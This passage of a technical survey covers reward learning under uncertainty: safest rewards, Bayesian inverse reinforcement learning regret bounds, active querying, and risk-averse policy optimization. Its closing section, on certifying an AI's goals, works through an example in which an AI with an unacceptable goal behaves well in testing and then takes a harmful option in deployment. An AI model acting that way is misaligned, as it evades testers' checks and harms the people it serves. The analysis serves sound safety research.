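*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the first version of this work, uses the example of a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Two candidate rewards fit this behavior. Under the first, the driver always goes fast, and under the second, the driver speeds only when late. When the driver isn't late, the first predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50. The safest prediction is 75, which is off by at most 25, but neither reward produces it.

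In geometry, this kind of point is called a Chebyshev center, meaning that its greatest distance from any member of a set is as small as possible. The center can lie outside the set, as it can in the gap between the driver's two rewards, and this can happen even when the set is convex and has no gaps. Suppose an agent acts once, and the consistent rewards for its three actions are (1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5) and every weighted average of the two. A reward that makes the third action the only best one leads to a loss of at most 0.5, but no consistent reward does this. Even at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all three actions tie, and a planner that breaks the tie badly can lose 1.

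How much the safest reward helps depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like a distance, meaning it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the safest reward can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary consistent one. For regret, which doesn't behave like a distance, the benefit can be much larger. On the open road, weights of (0, 0) are consistent with overtaking, but a planner given those weights might follow the truck and have a regret of 9. Weights of (0.6, −0.4) make overtaking the only optimal policy, and overtaking has zero regret under every consistent reward.

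The safest reward for estimating D can always be a consistent one, because the average of the rewards behind m and M is in the convex set and gives the midpoint. In Alice's case, Lazzati and Metelli report values of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.02 for the ball, square and triangle. The square's value is almost five times the true one, so a reward that is safe for this comparison may be a poor choice for another application. In a separate paper, they plan with the average of a bounded set of consistent rewards, aiming for typical performance instead of the best worst case.

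Choosing a reward can also give a worse guarantee than choosing a policy directly. On the closed road, tossing a coin between the truck and the verge limits regret to 4.5, but no weights on speed and grass make a planner do this. Any weights either favor one option or make the two equal, in which case the planner might pick either, so the best guarantee from choosing weights is a regret of 9. The later version of the framework avoids this problem by letting x be a policy or a number as well as a reward.

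## Confidence bounds from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A worst-case guarantee treats all consistent rewards alike, so one far-fetched reward can determine the bound. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives each reward a probability instead. A designer can then set aside the least likely rewards and bound a policy's regret under the rest.

### Assigning probabilities to rewards

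The calculation starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before anyone has seen a demonstration. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values sum to 1. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that a demonstrator with a given reward would take the observed actions. The usual likelihood is a noisy-choice model:

P(action a in state s) = e^(c × Q(s, a)) / (sum of e^(c × Q(s, b)) over all actions b)

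Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The confidence parameter c, which many papers write as β, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At c = 0 every action is equally likely, and mistakes become rarer as c grows. The posterior, or updated probability of each reward, is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every demonstrated action, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

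Suppose an observer behind the truck thinks the driver ahead is equally likely to be one of two people. The first has weights of 0.6 on speed and −0.4 on grass. The second enjoys grass and has weights of 0.5 on each. The driver then overtakes on the left.

| Probability | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The first driver overtakes | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| The grass-loving driver overtakes | 0.31 | 0.01 |
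| The driver loves grass, given that the driver overtook | 0.42 | 0.01 |

A single overtaking would rule out the grass-loving driver if the demonstrations were exactly optimal, but under noisy choice it only makes that driver less likely, by an amount that c determines.

With many features the posterior has no simple formula, so programs draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). With a uniform prior, the procedure is:

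1. Start from any allowed weights.
2. Propose slightly different weights on the same scale.
3. Compute the best policy for the proposed weights, which gives the Q values and therefore the likelihood.
4. Move to the proposed weights if their likelihood is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

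In the long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Turning samples into a bound

Value at Risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss distribution. The 0.95-VaR of a policy's regret is the level that the regret stays within with 95% posterior probability. To bound it, Brown and Niekum compute the policy's regret under each of N sampled rewards, sort the results from smallest to largest, and return the one at position

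k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2, rounded up

where α is the quantile and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, k is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest regret. The policy can come from any source, including another learning algorithm or a human designer.

The extra 11 places allow for sampling error. Each independent sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true VaR, so about 950 of the 1,000 do, give or take 7. The 950th regret would underestimate the VaR about half the time. The formula approximates a binomial distribution with a normal one, and an exact binomial calculation would give the 962nd regret instead.

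However, the samples from an MCMC chain are not independent, because each one is a small step from the last. If 1,000 samples held as much information as 50 independent ones, no position in the list would give 95% confidence. Even the largest of 50 independent regrets exceeds the 0.95-VaR with a probability of only 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Brown and Niekum run their chain for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th sample after that. This leaves 495 samples and reduces the correlation but does not remove it. A chain may also fail to reach some region of plausible rewards, and this could not be detected from the sorted list.

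### Tests on 200 grids and a highway

Brown and Niekum test the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. Moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. Each grid has its own random true weights, and the expert acts optimally for 100 steps per demonstration. The evaluated policy comes from Abbeel and Ng's projection method. For comparison, Brown and Niekum rearrange Syed and Schapire's sample-size theorem to give a bound for a fixed number of demonstrations. This bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples can stray from its expected value.

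| 95% confidence bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Grids where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy on these grids can have a regret above 10, so the Hoeffding-style numbers in the table give no information. Brown and Niekum calculate that this bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. (For eight features, the formula in their appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration and 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94, so the published figures may be too high, but the gap is enormous either way.)

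The Hoeffding-style bound uses only the expert's average feature totals, which take many trajectories to estimate well. Bayesian IRL instead treats every action as evidence that the alternatives were worse, and one demonstration contains up to 100 such comparisons. It also relies on stronger assumptions, which the experiment satisfies. The expert is optimal, c is set to 100 to match, and the true weights come from the same uniform distribution as the prior.

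Brown and Niekum use a driving simulator to test whether the bounds can rank policies. The demonstrator avoids other cars and stays on the road for 100 steps, changing lanes at random. They compare VaR with a worst-case feature bound, which is the largest difference on any single feature between the policy's total and the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
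|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case feature bound rates the policy that aims for other cars as better than the safe one. The safe policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the bound allows for a reward that depends on that lane alone. Collisions take up fewer steps than lane positions, so they produce smaller differences. The VaR bound ranks all three policies correctly because the demonstrator kept dodging cars, which makes a reward based only on lanes unlikely.

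### Overconfidence in the demonstrator

The bound can fail when c is too high. Brown and Niekum repeat the grid test with a demonstrator who takes an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. When c is above 1 and at most 10, the bounds nearly always hold and are still tighter than the worst-case feature bound. At c = 50, the bounds often fall below the true regret.

This follows from the formula for noisy choice. Suppose the driver with weights of 0.6 and −0.4 stays behind the truck by mistake. Staying has a Q value 0.54 lower than overtaking, so at c = 50 the model makes it e⁻²⁷ times as likely as overtaking, or about 2 in a trillion. A few such mistakes make the true reward look almost impossible, and the posterior concentrates on rewards that make the mistakes look deliberate. The sampled regrets are then close together, which gives a low bound based on the wrong rewards.

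Earlier work had used values of c from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 isn't an unusual choice. On the test grids, we can tell that 50 fails by comparing the results with the true reward. The true reward isn't available in a real application, and Brown and Niekum leave the tuning of c to future work. A low c is safer but gives looser bounds, and at c = 0 the posterior equals the prior.

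A single value of c may also be the wrong model. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) points out that demonstrations in real datasets rarely come from one uniform expert, so its method sorts them into groups with different rewards, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Brown and Niekum found that the likelihood was sensitive to state-action pairs that appear much more often than others, so they removed duplicates. Removing them makes the posterior depend less on how often the expert visits each state, but it discards evidence that the noisy-choice model would count.

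### Three meanings of confidence

The guarantees in this field make three different claims, even when they all sound like "the regret is below 5":

| Claim | Needs from the prior | Needs from the behavior model |
|---|---|---|
| The bound holds for every reward in the set | Nothing except limits on the allowed rewards | It must keep the true reward in the set |
| The bound holds for 95% of the posterior probability | Sensible probabilities for all rewards | Correct probabilities for the expert's actions |
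| The method gives a true bound in 95% of repeated experiments | Nothing, if the proof covers every reward | A correct account of how the data vary between experiments |

Syed and Schapire's theorem gives a bound that would hold in at least 95% of repeated experiments, where each experiment records a new random sample of the expert's trajectories. The theorem needs no model of why the expert acts as it does. But it only compares the learner with the expert, so turning it into a bound on regret requires assuming that the expert is optimal.

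Brown and Niekum's VaR bound is a claim about posterior probability. Its formula includes a second 95% confidence level (z = 1.645), which covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. Running the sampler for longer reduces that error but can't correct a bad prior or a wrong value of c.

The car example shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose an observer has a uniform prior, sets c very high and sees the driver overtake on the open road. The posterior is then almost uniform over drivers with a weight of t on speed and −(1 − t) on grass, where t is between 0 and 1. On the road with the left lane closed, following the truck has a regret of 9(2t − 1) if t is above one half, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case regret is 9, and the 0.95-VaR is 8.1, the regret at t = 0.95.

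If the driver's true weights are 0.97 and −0.03, following the truck has a regret of 8.46. In every repetition of the experiment, the driver overtakes and the observer calculates a bound of 8.1, so the bound fails every time. It holds 95% of the time only on average over drivers drawn from the prior. The 98% on the test grids is also an average of this kind.

The prior matters most where the demonstrations provide little information, and even a uniform prior depends on the choice of units. Suppose the designer again counts wheels on the grass, so that the grass feature is 4 on the verge, and uses a uniform prior over the new weights. The probability that the driver prefers the verge to the truck drops from 50% to 20%, and the 0.95-VaR of following the truck drops from 8.1 to 6.75.

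One can avoid the prior by building a confidence set around the estimated reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with ellipsoids, which are narrow in directions the data determine well and wide in others. The proof still assumes the expert's behavior follows the model.

### Choosing what to ask and when to stop

If the VaR is too high, a robot can ask for another demonstration where its policy might do worst. Suppose a person places a vase in the center of a table. The person might want it in the center, above a cup, or anywhere on the table, and only a different arrangement of the table would reveal which. In Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot chooses its questions with a method called ActiveVaR:

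1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the best policy for the most probable reward.
2. For every possible starting state, compute the VaR of that policy's regret.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest VaR, and add the answer to the data.
4. Stop when the highest VaR is below a threshold ε.

On a grid with only a few informative states, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst actual regret below 0.01. ActiveVaR's advantage was smaller on grids where almost any question was informative. When the robot shows a trajectory and asks the person to mark the good and bad parts, ActiveVaR chooses the trajectory in 0.01 seconds. An earlier method that maximizes information gain takes 866 seconds, but it learns more from each question.

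Asking about a state with a high VaR may reveal little if the VaR comes from a decision several steps later. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and instead choose the question expected to reveal most about where the policy goes wrong. They aim for a policy whose regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, which also limits the VaR.

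They prove that the expected number of questions needed to reach this target is finite, even with a noisy expert. Until a policy meets the target, there is some state where the current policy may be making a serious mistake. The expert would tend to act differently there depending on whether the policy is right or wrong, so asking about that state yields at least some minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is limited, so the questions must eventually use it up.

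For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, c = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the resulting limit is about 1.5 trillion questions, far too many to help with planning. In an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the 0.1 targets within 50 questions. It did better than ActiveVaR there, but the two performed about equally on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere. The proof assumes the learner knows c. Its probabilities come from the posterior, so they depend on the prior and the behavior model, as Brown and Niekum's bound does.

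A robot can also use the bound to tell its teacher that it has seen enough demonstrations. Because the scale of raw regret is arbitrary, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) divides the regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one. A value of 0 then means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when its 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR of this normalized regret falls below a threshold such as 0.3.

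Trinh and colleagues compare this rule with two simpler ones: stopping when new demonstrations no longer change the robot's policy, and stopping when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations held back for testing. In a grid world and a driving task, the VaR rule was almost always right about whether the robot had seen enough demonstrations, and it needed at least 25% fewer than the rule based on held-back demonstrations. The rule based on an unchanging policy stopped earlier but was wrong much more often, since several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

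Hoeffding-style bounds would require too many demonstrations to be practical for this purpose. On the same kind of grid, Syed and Schapire's would require 146,166 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 3.7 million for 0.1. Letting the robot choose its questions by VaR reduces the number of states it has to ask about by a further 13%.

The robot stops too early more often when the teacher makes mistakes, but it did so in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The VaR rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the grid world's states, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. People also rated its policies slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

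Checking the bound after every demonstration adds another source of error. Each check has up to a 5% chance of underestimating the VaR because of random sampling, and one low estimate is enough to end the teaching. Drawing more samples makes these underestimates smaller.

### Larger tasks

Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every reward it samples, which takes more than 10 hours per sample for an Atari game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this planning by learning from rankings of demonstrations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the likelihood of a ranking depends only on the total reward of each demonstration. The reward is linear in 64 features that a neural network learns beforehand, so computing each total takes one 64-term dot product. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples in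 about five minutes.

A lower bound on return can be used to look for policies that exploit flaws in the learned reward. In a test on the game Beam Rider with the score hidden, one policy does nothing, which keeps the game running until it times out. Its true score is 0, but its average return over the posterior is 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of the best ordinary policy tested. Its lower bound, the 5th percentile of return, is −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary policy.

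The results for Breakout are less reassuring. The 5th percentile is higher for doing nothing (1.0) than for a weak policy that scores points (0.5). A policy trained on the most probable reward scores 401, far more than any demonstration, but its 5th percentile is −370. The bound mainly flags behavior unlike the demonstrations, whether good or bad. Adding one game by the idle policy and one by the high-scoring policy to the ranking corrected their 5th percentiles to −13.5 and 289, respectively.

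*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) returns to demonstrations without rankings. Its method, QVIRL, learns a probability distribution over Q values instead of rewards. It can compute a reward from the Q values in one step, so it doesn't need to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. Instead of sampling from the posterior, QVIRL approximates it with a bell-shaped distribution that a neural network can learn, even from raw screen images.

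On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, the true reward of a state fell within QVIRL's 90% interval 90% of the time. The rate was 89% for a slower MCMC method and 52% for an earlier fast approximation, whose intervals were therefore far too narrow. In this test, the noise in the simulated expert matched the behavior model.

A VaR bound also requires an accurate estimate of the tail, the small share of rewards under which a policy does badly, and QVIRL seems weaker there. Policies trained with QVIRL for their worst 10% of outcomes did less well than ones trained with MCMC samples. The calibration test also covers only small grids, because no accurate posterior is available for larger tasks. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, choosing questions with QVIRL and ActiveVaR worked much better than choosing them at random. In the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, QVIRL's scores were close to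 those of a leading method that learns no posterior.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian IRL with language models as the demonstrators. They train models with up to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then try to recover that reward by comparing each trained model's text with the original model's. For the largest model, the inferred reward is higher for the trained model's text in 77% of test pairs.

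The posterior narrows over five rounds of data, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that ambiguity is falling. But it shows this only for the rewards their model can represent, which are weighted sums of fixed text features. If the model is wrong, a posterior can narrow just as much around a wrong answer, as it did for the grid demonstrator at c = 50. They also find that the uncertainty of the inferred reward rises with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is largely a consequence of using a linear reward, because unusual feature values multiply the remaining uncertainty in the weights.

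A more practical test is to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments, but with rewards from later rounds it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real classifier. Bou and colleagues don't bound the regret of any policy. They could check the inferred reward only because they had chosen the true one.

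## Criteria less cautious than the worst case

A posterior can help choose a policy as well as evaluate one. Suppose ten equally likely rewards fit the demonstrations. Policy A returns 10 under nine of them and −40 under the tenth, while policy B returns 4 under all ten. A has the higher average return, 5 against 4, but B is the maxmin policy. B would still be the maxmin policy if the tenth reward had a probability of one in a million.

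This insensitivity to probability is the main objection to worst-case methods. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car with a robot vacuum. The car should slow down or change lanes for an unfamiliar object in the road, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Crossing an unfamiliar pattern on the floor is much less risky for the vacuum, yet a maxmin policy will avoid the pattern if the designer's limits on the reward allow a large enough penalty for crossing it. Even a self-driving car can be too cautious, for example if it never merges onto a busy highway.

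Supporters of maxmin also limit how pessimistic it can be. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* uses one worst-case reward for the whole task and suggests that earlier work may be too pessimistic in letting that reward change with each step or trajectory.

### Where the probabilities come from

The usual reply is that a probability is only as reliable as the prior behind it. A has the higher average only if the tenth reward has a probability below 12%. If the demonstrations fit all ten rewards equally well, the posterior equals the prior, so a designer who doesn't know beforehand whether that probability is 10% or 15% can't find out from the demonstrations.

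Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who has no domain knowledge and so no clear way to choose a prior. They look for the policy that does best against the worst possible prior. Their theory covers unknown transition probabilities with a known reward, but the central argument also applies to unknown rewards. A policy's expected regret under a prior is a weighted average of its regrets under the individual rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest when the prior puts all its probability on the worst reward. If every prior is allowed, minimizing the worst-case expected regret is therefore the same as minimax regret.

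For a finite list of rewards, the minimax-regret policy is also an optimal policy under the worst-case prior. On the road with the left lane closed, that policy chooses between the truck and the verge by coin toss. The worst-case prior there gives equal probability to a driver who cares only about speed and one who cares only about grass. Anyone who finds the coin toss too cautious is in effect rejecting that prior. In experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues found minimax policies more robust than policies based on a uniform prior.

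A designer can also compromise by starting from one prior and letting an opponent shift it, at a price that rises with the size of the shift. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of language models on people's judgments. Whether it starts from Bayesian reasoning or from such an opponent, it arrives at the same formula, whose cautious version is

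effective reward = −β log E( e^(−r/β) )

Here E averages over the possible rewards r, and a smaller β means more caution. A and B are two answers a model could give, and B is always worth 4. The value of A rises toward its average of 5 as β grows and falls toward its worst case of −40 as β shrinks. It equals 4 when β is about 125.

### Weighing the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik's method, BROIL, lets the designer set the balance directly. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

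λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of return)

The averages are over the posterior, and λ is between 0 and 1. Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the probability. With α = 0.9, the tail in the example contains only the tenth reward, so A scores 5λ − 40(1 − λ) and B scores 4. A scores higher only if λ is above 44/45, or about 0.98.

The result also depends on α. With α = 0.8, the tail holds two rewards, A's CVaR is −15, and A wins when λ is above 0.95. The result now depends on the rewards' probabilities as well. If the tenth reward had a probability of one in a thousand, A's CVaR at α = 0.9 would be 9.5, and A would win at every λ.

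VaR would be a poor replacement for CVaR here. Policy A returns at least 10 with 90% probability, so its 0.9-VaR is 10, and it would still be 10 if the −40 return were −4,000. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard. CVaR is never higher than VaR, so a policy whose 0.9-CVaR is 4 returns at least 4 with 90% posterior probability.

CVaR is easier to optimize because it has an equivalent form:

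CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (average shortfall below σ) / (1 − α) ]

For policy A with α = 0.9 and σ = 10, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the formula gives 10 − 5 / 0.1 = −40. This form turns the whole problem into a linear program with three kinds of variables:

- the discounted visits to each state-action pair, which must be possible in the environment
- the number σ
- one shortfall for each sampled reward, which must be at least 0 and at least σ minus the policy's return under that reward

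The visits determine the policy, as in Syed's linear program. A laptop solved the program for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes, not counting the time to draw the reward samples.

Setting λ = 1 amounts to planning with the average reward. Setting λ = 0, with α so high that the tail holds a single sample, gives the maxmin policy over the sampled rewards.

The designer can also replace each return with the policy's advantage over the demonstrator. This makes no difference at λ = 1, because the demonstrator's average return does not depend on the policy. At lower values of λ, it changes which rewards are in the tail. With raw returns, the tail contains rewards that penalize everything, including outcomes that no policy can avoid. With relative returns, it contains rewards under which the policy falls furthest behind the demonstrator, or outperforms it by the least.

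### An aging machine and an ambiguous route

Brown and colleagues first test BROIL on a factory machine that passes through four stages of aging. At each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small risk of being very expensive, and that risk grows as the machine ages. They sample 2,000 rewards from a prior, without demonstrations, and set α to 0.99. The policy never replaces parts at λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them at the second and third stages and always does at the fourth. Policies at intermediate values of λ have a slightly lower average return and a much better CVaR.

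The second test is a grid with an exit in one corner and white and red squares that carry unknown penalties. A single demonstration reaches the exit over white squares, so it doesn't show how bad the red squares are or whether a shortcut through them is worthwhile. The learner samples 2,000 rewards from the posterior and sets α to 0.95.

| Method | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| BROIL, λ = 1 | Takes a shortcut through red |
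| BROIL, λ = 0, raw return | Cuts through red at the far right |
| BROIL, λ = 0, relative to the demonstrator | Avoids red |
| Maxmin against the demonstrator | Avoids red, but acts randomly and can be slow to exit |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Acts randomly, sometimes crossing red or moving away from the exit |

The raw-return policy crosses some red squares because white squares may also lower the return, and a longer route crosses more white squares. The fourth row is the linear program for Syed and Schapire's game, modified to allow weights of either sign. When a feature's weight could have either sign, the learner aims to match the demonstrator's total for that feature, which explains the random behavior.

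BROIL beats both competing methods on average performance and on CVaR. But the comparison uses the same 2,000 sampled rewards that BROIL optimized, and for those samples no policy can beat BROIL's on both measures at once. It shows how much worse the other methods perform if the posterior is right, but it doesn't test the posterior itself. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

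### Larger tasks

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It improves a policy in small steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the recordings under every sampled reward, and find the σ that gives the CVaR.
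3. Adjust the policy to raise its return under all the rewards, giving extra weight to those under which its return is σ or less.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, a reward in the tail gets 11 times the weight of an equally likely reward outside it. Scoring the same recordings under many rewards takes more computation but no extra experience in the environment.

One test resembles the choice between A and B. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, and a gray area lies on the direct route. Being in the gray area earns the robot 5 on average, but carries a 5% chance of losing 500. The robot drives straight through when λ is high, partly avoids the area at λ = 0.45, and goes almost entirely around it when λ is low. However, the policy trained at λ = 0 has a worse average return and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. An exact optimizer would have found the best CVaR at λ = 0, so training was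 unstable there.

In another test, a robot should collect trash and stay out of a gray border. It learns from three pairs of demonstrations, and in each pair one demonstration is marked as better.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the gray border |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Copy the better demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Optimize the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Optimize the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |

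Caution also improved ordinary performance here. The preferred demonstrations spend a lot of time on the white floor, so the average reward gives about as much for being there as for picking up trash, and the robot has little incentive to collect any. Many of the sampled rewards penalize the white floor, so a policy that must also do well under those can't rely on staying there and collects trash instead.

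The demonstrations for a simulated arm never included one region. The arm spent 1.7 steps there with PG-BROIL and 13.5 when it optimized the average reward, which happened to be positive for that region. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7.

Javed and colleagues report the best λ they found, which was 0.8 for the trash task and 0.3 for Boxing. A learner that doesn't know the true reward couldn't have picked these values by checking scores. The tests on demonstrations are evidence against trusting a single reward, but they don't settle whether maxmin is too cautious, because none of them includes a policy that is maxmin over the consistent rewards.

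### Planning with the average reward

In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli minimize average regret instead of focusing on the tail. They object that worst-case methods can be too conservative and are hard to compute, and that the bias from limiting rewards to one bounded set instead of another is unknown. The computational objection applies to regret but not to the lowest return. The objection about the bounded set applies equally to averages, and much of the paper is about fixing that problem.

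Average regret is easy to minimize. The best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on the chosen policy, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average return. Because return is linear in the reward, maximizing average return is the same as planning with the centroid, which is the average of the consistent rewards.

A uniform prior over bounded rewards favors some policies over others, both in the earlier example with four deterministic policies and when the expert is soft-optimal. Suppose a soft-optimal expert with randomness set to 1 chooses between two actions in a single state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. An expert who picks both actions equally often must assign them the same reward, which can be anywhere in a range of length 2. If the expert instead picks one action a third of the time, that action's reward must be log 2, or about 0.69, lower than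 the other's. The lower reward can then be anywhere in a range of length only 1.31, so the prior favors the expert who splits evenly.

With their alternative prior, which limits returns and penalties instead of rewards, the centroid for an optimal expert has a very simple form after rescaling:

- In states the expert visits, the expert's action gets 1 and every other action gets 0.
- In states the expert never visits, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions.

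The part of the reward that comes from the value of each state is as often positive as negative, so it averages to zero. That leaves the penalty for rejected actions, which has the same average for all of them. In an unvisited state, the expert is equally likely to have chosen any action, so each action gets an equal share.

Finding the centroid also takes little data. If the expert visits 100 states and each appears in at least 10% of recordings, 76 recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability, provided each recording has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

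In the expert's own environment, any policy that is optimal under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward, as long as the behavior model is correct. This guarantee doesn't extend to new environments. In one simulation, the new environment reverses the direction in which each arrow action moves the agent, but the learned policy still tends to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. This makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to reach a particular place.

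The closed road gives a stronger example. The demonstrator moved left from behind the truck and never used the verge. Under the centroid, both remaining choices behind the truck get 0 because the demonstrator rejected them, while every choice on the verge gets 1/3. Staying on the verge returns 3 in total and following the truck returns 0. The car therefore drives onto the verge, with a regret of 9 if the driver cares only about grass. The maxmin policy follows the truck. The two options tie if we instead average over the weights on speed and grass, with every trade-off equally likely.

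Lazzati and Metelli use their prior to reach a compromise and don't assume that the expert's reward was drawn from it. Their average regret therefore doesn't measure how likely a bad outcome is. Even someone who believed the prior would get only a loose limit on that probability. Regret is never negative, so the probability that it exceeds ten times its average is at most 10%.

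## Testing whether every goal an AI might hold is acceptable

All of these criteria help a designer act for a person whose reward is unknown. The unknown goals could instead belong to an AI, where a goal is a reward function that the AI maximizes. A tester who knows what people want watches the AI in tests and works out which goals would explain its choices. A certificate of acceptable goals is a proof that every one of those goals would lead to acceptable behavior in deployment.

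### The reversed claim

| | Learning from demonstrations | Certifying an AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The human's reward | The AI's goal |
| Who chooses the policy | A designer who doesn't know the reward | The AI, according to its goal |
| Claim to prove | Some policy has low regret under every possible human reward | Every policy that is optimal for some possible AI goal has low regret under the human's reward |

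Write h for the human's reward and C for the set of goals consistent with the AI's behavior in tests. The certificate then states:

for every goal g in C, and every policy π that is optimal for g in deployment, regret(h, π) ≤ threshold

In learning, the designer needs only one policy and can choose one that hedges. On the road with the left lane closed, tossing a coin to choose between the truck and the verge limits the expected regret to 4.5, whatever the driver wants. The designer can't hedge this way for an AI that already has a goal, because the AI will act on that goal. Suppose an AI overtakes on the open road and the human's weights are 0.1 on speed and −0.9 on grass. If the AI's weights are 0.9 and −0.1, it takes the verge every time on the closed road, and the human's regret is 7.2. A single such goal in C is enough to rule out the certificate, however many harmless goals C also contains.

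In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, a designer who can't get below the threshold can still deploy the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. A tester has no policy to choose, so the tester can fix a failed certificate only by running better tests that remove the bad goals from C or by taking away the options that make those goals harmful.

The certificate doesn't require the tester to find the AI's goal. It also allows the goals in C to lead to different choices, which Skalse and colleagues' yes-or-no condition for feedback does not. For example, if an AI might want either of two free parking spaces and the human doesn't mind which it takes, both goals are acceptable.

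Searching for the worst goal is awkward because an AI's choice can jump from one option to another after a tiny change in the goal's weights. If the list of options is short, the tester can instead check, for each unacceptable option, whether any goal in C makes it optimal. The conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, so each check is a linear program.

### A test that misses a dangerous goal

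Suppose every option has two features and the human's weights on them are (1, 0.2). In the test, the AI chooses once among options a, b and c, and picks a, as the human would. In deployment it can also choose d.

| Option | Features | Value to the human, weights (1, 0.2) | Value to an AI with weights (1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| c | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.96 |
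| d (deployment only) | (−1, 4) | −0.2 | 1.4 |

Let the AI's unknown weights be w₁ and w₂. Preferring a to b means w₁ ≥ w₂. Preferring a to c means 0.4w₁ ≥ 0.6w₂, so w₂ is at most two thirds of w₁. In deployment, the AI takes d instead of a if −w₁ + 4w₂ > w₁, so w₂ must be more than half of w₁. An AI with a positive w₁ and a w₂ between one half and two thirds of it therefore passes the test and then takes d. The weights (1, 0.6) are one example, and the human's regret is 1.2.

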